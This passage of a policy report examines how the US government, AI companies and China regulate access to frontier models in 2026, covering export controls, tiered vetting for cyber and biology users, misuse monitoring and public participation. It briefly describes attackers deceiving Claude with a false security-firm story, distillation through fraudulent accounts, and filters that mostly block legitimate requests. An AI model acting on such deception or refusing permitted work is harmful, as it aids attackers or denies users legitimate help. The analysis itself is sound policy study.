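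Anthropic accepted conditions. Lutnick said in a letter quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* that the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards and releases for "future models". Anthropic separately promised designated officials early access to test its most capable models and their safeguards, with its own staff present, and offered computing power for government research.

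The company also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but interrupts harmless coding work more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. This finding is awkward for the government, which acted while the old safeguards were in place.

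Informal control over access to Mythos 5 outlasted the licence requirement. After the requirement ended, Anthropic was still working out with officials which additional partners could have the model.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department relied on export law because it had no law on model releases. It used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter cited two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

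Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new claims in this. Commerce had never claimed that a model itself, as distinct from its source code or weights, was a controlled technology. It had also never treated remote use of a program as an export. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

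Commerce's best argument for treating access to a model as an export is that if a foreign laboratory can copy the model's abilities from its answers, known as distillation, then access is partly a transfer of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. An engineer can also work backwards, slowly and laboriously, from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program as an export.

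A separate problem with the intelligence provision is that it concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown acknowledges that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no precedent for a worldwide rule on those grounds.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, before any court had ruled on these questions, so the government can try the same legal theory again.

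### GPT-5.6 and the customer list

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still subject to controls. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

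OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview to about 20 partners instead of the general launch it had planned. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, used milder language, saying the company had told the government about the partners' participation. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders, among others.

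During the preview, CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. The Commerce Department then approved a wide release, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, and the public got the model on July 9. Altman described the weeks of talks with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary as a "collaborative back and forth" in which OpenAI made many changes, according to Fortune (2026). He thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but disliked the government "picking the customers".

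Altman is right to distinguish testing a model from approving its customers. Testing produces information about the model's dangers, whereas approving customers one at a time gives officials influence over which businesses get a valuable tool first. A government worried about hacking could instead publish the qualifications for early access and let any company that met them apply.

### From an unpublished framework to the December deadlines

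The 60-day period set by the June order ended at the start of August. The administration invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others to review a draft of the voluntary framework but had published nothing about how companies would submit models or how officials would test them, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). It reportedly completed the framework within days and kept the text private. Several senators wrote to ask what was in it.

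The next agreement was public. On September 29 six companies signed a Joint Commitment with the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It contained four commitments but no dates. The dates came on December 3, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. They appear in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

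- By December 31, 2026, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet examined anything. The deadlines cover how a company runs itself and don't define when the government may hold back a model. The Joint Commitment made some of the dealings between Washington and the laboratories public, but it did not explain those that had delayed three models in June.

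### Licensing without a statute

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, makes the fullest case that the voluntary scheme is in effect a licence. It concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the combination did. The government decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, and companies have seen what can happen to a developer that falls out with officials. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after Anthropic had lost its models, so its consent is little evidence that it would have agreed if it had felt free to refuse.

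The administration's account relies on the text of the order, which disclaims licensing and makes participation optional. OpenAI also described its preview as a step taken at the government's request. On this view, the letter to Anthropic was an ordinary use of export powers against a specific danger, separate from the voluntary framework.

Statements by two officials made that separation hard to maintain. A congressman asked Kessler how the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's pathway. When Lutnick announced Fable's return, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

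For 18 days, Anthropic literally needed a licence to serve foreign users. OpenAI faced a weaker constraint, a request backed by a credible threat. Whether that amounts to a standing licensing system depends on what would happen if a company declined such a request and released its model anyway, and Kessler's answer suggests that the company would receive a letter.

A licensing system can be legitimate, and the think tank itself wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily. But the American arrangement does badly on the ordinary requirements for such a system. Its criteria, for example, are secret. Secrecy has some justification, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well on them, and published hacking tests might help attackers. But the government could keep the questions classified and still publish what kind of result leads to a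 delay. Mayer Brown suggests something similar within export law, a public control entry from which every developer could learn which technical thresholds concern the government.

The government also gave few reasons. The letter to Anthropic did not specify which military intelligence uses the models made possible, and the public learned its contents on June 16 only because Bloomberg published it. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat at Kessler's hearing, objected that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Replying to another member, Kessler said that more regulation did not mean more national security.

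Anthropic could have gone to court, but courts are slow. The best guide to how long a case might take is its other dispute with the government, over how the military could use its models. In late February and early March 2026, Trump and the Secretary of War designated the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the record behind those actions as "slim". Fortune (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin ruled in late August, about six months after the dispute began, that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. A developer whose new model is losing its lead every week would usually rather negotiate than wait that long.

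The supply chain ruling also makes it harder to assume that the government treated Anthropic fairly in June. But it doesn't prove that the export controls were retaliation. A different department imposed them and lifted them fairly quickly, and OpenAI also had to wait, even though it was on better terms with the administration.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the government do? | It required an export licence | It asked for a limited launch |
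| When? | Three days after release | Before release |
| Which customers had access meanwhile? | None at first; from June 26, approved US organisations could use Mythos 5 | About 20 approved partners |
| How long did the public wait? | 19 days for Fable 5 | 13 days |

Some of the difference comes from timing, since officials can ask for a limited launch only beforehand. Anthropic's treatment was still much harsher, and without published criteria nobody outside the government can tell whether the danger was also greater. The Center for American Progress imagines worse cases, such as officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public might not find out if it did, because the rules are secret and the list of partners is private.

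### China's registration system

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023 and apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A provider must pass a security assessment and register if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes any general chatbot.

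The provider first tests its own service against a published technical standard. It then submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, with details of its training data and its methods for blocking forbidden content. The provincial office checks the documents, tries out the model and passes the application to the national regulator. An approved service receives a number and appears on a public list. A company that builds an app on a model already on the list can use a lighter provincial procedure.

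The standard is far more specific than anything the American government has published. The 2024 version lists 31 risks, from subversion of state power to discrimination and breaches of trade secrets. The provider must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When testers draw 1,000 of them, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer.

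The last requirement is sensible because it stops a provider from passing with a chatbot that refuses nearly everything. But none of the 31 risks concerns whether a model can break into computer systems. The Chinese tests mostly measure what a chatbot says, above all about politics, while the American tests measure what a model can do, so a model could pass one set and fail the other.

The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 439 by the end of June 2025. A government can therefore process hundreds of applications if it has a written standard and provincial staff to apply it. The list names only the services that passed, so readers can't tell from it how many applicants failed or gave up, or whether well-connected companies were approved faster.

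Registration is compatible with open-weight publication because it applies to public services, not to weights. Under these rules, DeepSeek could publish R1's weights without approval but needed approval to offer its chatbot to the Chinese public. A Chinese company that downloads R1 must register if it turns the model into a public chatbot, but not if only its own staff use it. The state keeps control over what most people in China see from chatbots and lets its laboratories compete for users abroad. But it gives up control over what people do with downloaded copies, including retraining them to remove the refusals that the tests required.

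### Weeks, months and unknown benefits

The American delays were short, but China's can be longer. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and did not open it to the general public until August 31, although much of that wait came before the new rules took effect. The length of a delay also matters less to a company than whether it can plan for it. A developer that knows a review takes 30 days can start the review 30 days earlier. Anthropic could not plan this way in June because the framework was still two months away. Its safeguards had already been through weeks of testing with the government before launch.

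It is much harder to say whether approval made anyone safer. The clearest American gain is Anthropic's new classifier, but the hole it closed apparently gave attackers only what they could also get from other models. OpenAI's changes may have mattered more, but outsiders cannot compare the model it first proposed to release with the one it released. Nobody can observe the attacks that a delay prevented, or the flaws that defenders would have fixed with earlier access.

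All three American models were released or made available again within three weeks, and each government decision ended in approval. The episode therefore provides little evidence about the case for which people most want a licensing system, in which a model is truly dangerous, its developer wants to sell it anyway, and officials have to keep refusing approval for months.

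## How does regulated access decide who may use a model?

Regulated access depends on keeping the weights on the provider's servers, where every request comes from an account. The provider checks the request against the rules for that account, runs the model, checks the answer, and usually keeps a record of both. It can give two customers different capabilities from the same weights, and it can later cut off either one. For example, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offers one underlying model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 for the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted security teams and life scientists.

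Companies normally decide alone, under their own rules, who counts as a security team. The US government took part in such decisions in June 2026.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early attempt to hold back a language model for safety reasons, in this case the fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Between releases, OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside researchers, and when it published the largest in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. But the delay could restrict access only until someone else built a comparable model. In August, the computer scientists Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published a replica of the full-size model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

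At each stage of the GPT-2 release, OpenAI published weights that anyone could download. With GPT-3, in 2020, it kept the weights and let customers send requests through an API. Toby Shevlane developed this practice into a general proposal in *Structured Access* (2022), arguing that developers should control how users interact with a system. The controls would include technical ones, such as limits on what the software will do, and bureaucratic ones, such as an application form. People could then use a system for safe purposes without being able to modify it or reach its dangerous capabilities. Developers would no longer have to choose between publishing a model and hiding it.

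### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic offered its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations rather than selling it to the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the organisations were given access so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to scan their own code and open-source code, test finished programs without seeing the source, and stage attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

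In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and for most a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing organisations by the harm an attack could cause is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, but it favours large suppliers. A town's water company would never qualify, though it benefits if the maker of its control software does.

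The model found flaws that people had missed for decades. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic reported that by late May it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before.

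Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, which gives a better idea of how often the model was right. Mythos Preview reported 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. By May, reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of them. They found that 1,587 (91%) were real, but only 1,094 (62%) were as serious as the model had estimated.

Repairs came much more slowly. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by then, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Months later, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes, about 9 per cent of the roughly 2,300 findings that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn. The fixes covered only 0.8 per cent of all 26,153 findings, but Anthropic had not yet told maintainers about most of those findings.

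Anthropic's largest figure, at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, comes from a survey of some of the partners. Fewer than half of those surveyed disclosed how many flaws they had patched, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained about the May figures in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, where he disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and objects that Anthropic withholds details and asks for trust. Anthropic has to keep some details secret, because describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but it could publish every partner's repair rate without describing the flaws.

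It is also hard to say how much the programme has improved security. Todd reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited only two of 300 flaws discovered by Anthropic or its partners. Defenders may have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or attackers may never have wanted most of them, since they exploit other AI-discovered flaws at a similarly low rate. By October, Anthropic (2026) had conceded that the programme had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

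### Tiers for hackers and biologists

On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had loosened the safeguards on less capable models for vetted customers. Applicants now choose among three tiers (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply? | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
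| What work does it cover? | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software |
| How many people may use it? | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| How long should a review take? | Two days | Two weeks, though demand has made it longer | No target |

An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company gives its legal name, address and registration number. A company seeking Red Team Access must also provide evidence of its work, such as an industry accreditation or public credit for a flaw it discovered, and carry out background checks. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access. Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, are forbidden in every tier.

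Anthropic tested the tiers on simulated multi-stage attacks. Todd reports that the public model blocked every attempt at the first prompt and Defense Access blocked 46 of 50. Red Team Access blocked none and completed 34, as many as the model completed without safeguards. Real-time filters still stop a few actions at that level, such as deploying ransomware. An impostor who gained Red Team Access would otherwise have nearly all of the model's capabilities, so preventing misuse depends mostly on vetting and monitoring users.

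In May 2026, OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, had three levels: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with looser filters for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for a smaller group. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the three levels' responses to the same requests. When a user asked for working attack code for a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, the ordinary model refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. The version for verified defenders provided the code. When the user then asked to run the code against a live target, the defenders' version refused and GPT-5.5-Cyber did it.

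OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable. The public therefore already had a model of about the same ability, behind filters, whereas Anthropic at first kept Mythos Preview from the public. The two approaches have since grown more alike. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, and in November OpenAI launched a specialised model, which its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as a major leap in security research. At first, only a small number of approved customers could use it (Shao 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

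Biologists apply to Anthropic through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for cybersecurity does not loosen the biology filters, so a tester approved to work on power grid attacks still gets the ordinary refusals about dangerous pathogens. Separate approvals limit the damage from any one vetting mistake. The case for giving defenders a head start is also weaker in biology, because a software company can patch a flaw in days or weeks, while a new vaccine takes far longer.

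### What the provider can see and stop

A company that hosts its model can read the requests and answers it retains and compare accounts with similar activity. If it publishes the weights instead, it usually learns nothing about how people use their copies.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude's coding tool against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were running defensive tests, a false story of the kind that a check on a customer's business is meant to catch. Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the targets. No provider could have done any of this if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines. But Anthropic acted only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

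In a February 2026 report, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. Anthropic could trace the campaigns because it hosted the model, but its ordinary account checks had let in thousands of fake accounts.

Threat reports count only the misuse that a provider has noticed. If the number of banned accounts doubles, abuse may have grown or detection may have improved. Providers also can't see what happens to an answer once the user copies it elsewhere, and no single provider sees all of a project that an attacker splits among several companies' models. So although these reports are good evidence that monitoring sometimes works, they are a poor guide to how often it does.

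### Stolen accounts and false alarms

The companies in the February case reached Claude through proxy services, which hold large numbers of accounts and resell access to people the provider has excluded. Someone can also gain access by stealing an honest customer's password or the digital key that the customer's software uses to reach the model.

The verification programmes make stolen or rented accounts less useful. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace long-lived keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will not accept them at all. The stricter tiers require phishing-resistant logins, and OpenAI has required similar protection since June from individuals who use its most permissive models. By default, approval covers only a customer's own security work, and a firm that serves clients without separate permission can lose its place in the programme. These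 measures do little to stop an approved employee from misusing the model, so Anthropic still needs the logs.

Strict filters can also block legitimate work. Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). A programmer may need attack code to check that a fix works. Even approved users have some legitimate requests refused.

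Even an accurate filter can block mostly legitimate requests when malicious ones are rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a filter stops 99 per cent of malicious requests but also 1 per cent of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it stops 99 of the 100 malicious ones and 9,999 legitimate ones, so about 99 per cent of the requests it blocks are legitimate. Vetting lets the provider relax the filter only for people whose ordinary work would keep setting it off.

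### Who gets left out

Vetting takes time and money, and small applicants have less of both. Anthropic's programme is not available on free accounts. A small testing firm that lacks the usual accreditations can still qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year and employs at least two testers with recognised certificates. Even a highly skilled independent researcher cannot get beyond Defense Access.

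These conditions are easier to meet in a rich country with an established security industry. Under Specialized Access, a team that tests the power grid in Kenya or Brazil would also have its application reviewed in part by another country's government. In June, that government briefly barred all foreigners from the most capable Claude models.

The programmes have become more open. Regional hospitals and municipal utilities can now apply for Defense Access, and Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much per token as Mythos Preview did after the free credits ran out. Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations to Glasswing, but it wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

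One way to close that gap is to give people the model's results without the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and return only a patch or an alert. Neither a hospital nor a criminal who bought such a product could prompt the model. Anthropic also added $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software, and it later began offering open-source projects free scans. Providing only results seems the most promising approach for small organisations, which mostly want their systems repaired. It is less useful to a researcher with an unusual question, because there may be no product built to answer it.

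Privacy is harder to protect, because monitoring requires records of what customers do. Security specialists accept closer surveillance in exchange for models without the usual filters, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026). Mythos customers must by default let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. A security firm's data can include unpatched flaws in a client's network, so attackers have reason to steal the logs. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the records on infrastructure they control, where automated checks would run. Until then, some customers who already had an exemption may keep using the programme without data retention. This protects their secrets but leaves Anthropic less to investigate if one of them turns out to be an attacker.

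### Rules that the company can change

Anthropic says it may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Customers who build their defences on a model also depend on decisions unrelated to their own conduct.

In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. He wrote that its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The pause will last until the classifiers improve. Amodei also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, to improve its security and alignment (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026).

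Pausing releases was probably right if the filters were too weak, and it delayed some launches. But Anthropic set the standard that its own filters failed, and it will decide when they pass. A competitor with the same evidence could release its model. During the pause, Anthropic can offer any new frontier model only to customers it selects, so the selection rules matter more.

If access were governed by law, the provider could not rewrite the rules. A statute could define who qualifies, require reasons for a refusal, and let a court or regulator overturn it. Government control alone does not guarantee these protections, as the secretive American export controls of June showed. Under Specialized Access, a company decides with advice from a government, and a rejected applicant may never learn which of them objected.

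Publishing the criteria for access is the easiest improvement, and Anthropic has already done this in part. Its published requirements for cybersecurity are more detailed than anything the US government released about its own choices in June, but meeting them doesn't guarantee approval. Figures on approvals and refusals, broken down by country and size of applicant, would show whether the rules exclude people in practice. Impostors can also read published criteria, which is a good reason to require evidence that a provider can check with someone else, such as an entry in a public register.

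An applicant whom Anthropic rejects can apply again after seven days. Reapplying helps someone who sent the wrong document, but not someone who thinks the company misjudged the right one. An independent reviewer with a short deadline could hear such cases in private, without revealing how the company detects abuse. When a provider suspends an account, it should be able to cut off access before the review, since an attacker would otherwise keep using the model during the appeal.

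Safety researchers need stronger protection because testing a filter means trying to get past it, which looks like an attack, and they can lose their accounts if they succeed. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and not to suspend them without a fair process. Anthropic now gives some outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access much like an employee's. It announced in October that it could not veto METR's reports, though it could require narrow redactions. Anthropic still chose the evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wants legislation to include embedded evaluators.

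Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, national regulators rather than the companies vet researchers who study the risks of the largest online platforms, and the platforms must give approved researchers the data they need. A similar rule for frontier AI could let a regulator approve a critic whom the provider would have turned down. The researcher could work on the provider's own systems, so the provider would not have to hand over the model's weights.

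## What can the public decide under participatory oversight?

Anthropic decides who may use its least restricted models, sometimes with advice from the US government. Participatory oversight would give the public a say in such decisions. Its effect would depend mainly on whether the company or government can ignore what the public decides.

### From consultation to control

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) sorts citizens' involvement in public programmes into eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials stage participation to "educate" or "cure" the people who take part. Arnstein called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism because people may hear the plans, comment on them and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens gain real power only on the top three rungs. Partnership lets them bargain with officials,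 delegated power gives them most of the decision-making seats, and citizen control gives them full charge of a programme.

Ovadya and colleagues offer a similar scale for AI, inspired by the autonomy levels of self-driving cars. It measures how much of a decision has moved from a "unilateral authority", such as a company, to a democratic process. Here is how their levels would apply to the release of a new model:

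| Level | What does the public process do? | Who decides on the release? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company decides alone |
| 1 | It informs the decision | The company hears an assembly's advice and does as it likes |
| 2 | It specifies the decision | The assembly's decision takes effect unless the company vetoes it under rules fixed in advance |
| 3 | It makes a binding decision | The company must do what the assembly decides, if that is legal and feasible |
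| 4 | It starts automatically | Any model that meets a set condition goes to an assembly, whose decision is binding |
| 5 | It governs itself | Democratic bodies also decide when assemblies meet and how they work |

A higher level of participation is not always better. If the participants are badly informed or unrepresentative, a binding vote commits everyone to a poor decision. The public's influence also depends on what it is asked. A binding vote on a chatbot's tone may give the public less influence than non-binding advice on whether to release a dangerous model.

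### Citizens and auditors

Public participation differs from an expert audit, including one by evaluators embedded in a company. Auditors try to find out what a model can do and how likely it is to cause harm. Even if they agree that a release carries a one-in-five chance of a $2 billion attack, they have no special authority to say whether society should accept that chance in return for better medicine or cheaper software.

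In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that citizens' assemblies are good at deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and at judging later whether institutions kept to those decisions. They are bad at diagnosing technical incidents, which takes specialists, speed and sometimes secret information. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had set beforehand.

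### How a deliberative process works

The organiser first writes a remit, the question that participants have to answer. It then selects participants by lot. Usually it invites a large random sample, then chooses a group from those who accept that matches the population on characteristics such as age, sex and region. Participants read a briefing, question experts and talk in small groups with a facilitator. At the end they vote on recommendations or fill in a survey.

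In a Deliberative Poll, a method that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses, participants answer the same questions before and after a discussion so researchers can see how their views changed. A citizens' assembly usually meets for longer and writes its own proposals.

Citizens' assemblies normally can't make law. In Ireland, an assembly recommended in 2017 that the country change its constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament called a referendum, and voters approved the change in 2018. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' climate convention "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. An AI company that wanted to bind itself to an assembly's decisions would need a firmer commitment than a promise, such as a clause in its charter or a contract that someone else could enforce.

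### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles against which a model compares possible answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public to supply the principles.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. Each person voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and, after at least 30 votes, could add new ones. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that this kind of training could not meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

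Software then sorted the voters into two groups, A and B, according to how they voted. It scored each statement s by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

score(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)

The researchers kept statements that scored above about 0.723, roughly the score when 85 per cent of each group agrees. The larger group held nearly two-thirds of all voters, so a statement backed by 95 per cent of that group and 60 per cent of the smaller one would have about 83 per cent support overall. It would still fail, because it would score only 0.57.

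*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is a little inaccurate, because the scoring method protects minorities, but only if they vote together and are big enough for the software to find. A few dozen people with an unusual need could lose every vote. People with disabilities did better in this case, since the public's constitution included a principle on accessibility for them, which Anthropic's own constitution lacked.

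About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The researchers trained one model on each, keeping everything else the same. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did equally well at language and mathematics. It was also more likely to answer some questions. When someone asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

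The public had a lot of influence over the wording of the principles, but the researchers chose the cut-off for including them so that the new constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's. They also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, so someone could ask for a chatbot to be honest and kind without saying what it should do when it cannot be both.

The result governed a research model. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it deployed. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution. The political theorist Hélène Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote it with input from Claude and some outside experts. The experiment succeeded technically, but Anthropic mostly went back to writing the rules itself.

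### OpenAI's grants and survey

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI systems should follow, within the law (OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023)). Nearly 1,000 teams applied. One winner, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines for chatbots that more than 72 per cent of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported, even on vaccines.

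Less encouragingly, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many teams saw public opinion change often, sometimes from one day to the next. A company could ask the public repeatedly, but people may then wonder why any answer should be binding if it could change within days. OpenAI set up a team to build public input into its models.

That team's main consultation, in 2025, was about the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. For each of 5 to 20 prompts, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time.

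OpenAI then decided through internal review which disagreements should change the document. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience. It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people because of the risk of mass targeted persuasion, despite substantial support among participants. It postponed a change that would have let consenting adults generate erotica.

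The refusal on political content may well have been right. Someone ranking four answers on a screen judges each as a single reply and has no reason to consider the effect of ten million such replies before an election. But a longer process could have explained that danger to the participants and asked them again. OpenAI also acknowledges that it did not check the final changes with the people whose views it was interpreting. The process counts as consultation on both Arnstein's scale and the newer one.

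### Meta's forums

Meta has held larger discussions with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In October 2023, they brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants accepted human-like chatbots as long as users were told. During the discussions, more participants came to support letting chatbots draw on past conversations if users knew about it. People who had never used ChatGPT were more cautious at first than those who had, but the two groups' views generally moved closer together (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024).

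In October 2024, a forum of 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf (Meta's *Community Forums*). In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for a forum of 503 people in the United States and India. Academics and civil society groups checked the briefing for balance. Participants were wary of using agents for medical or financial tasks but became more open to it if the user had to approve the final action (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*).

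These are sensible views, but it is hard to find out what the companies did with them. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), Meta's governance director, Jennifer Broxmeyer, wrote that the company's teams were reviewing the 2023 findings, which "can help plan for future work". Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists what participants wanted but names no product that changed as a result.

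### Taiwan and the citizens' assemblies

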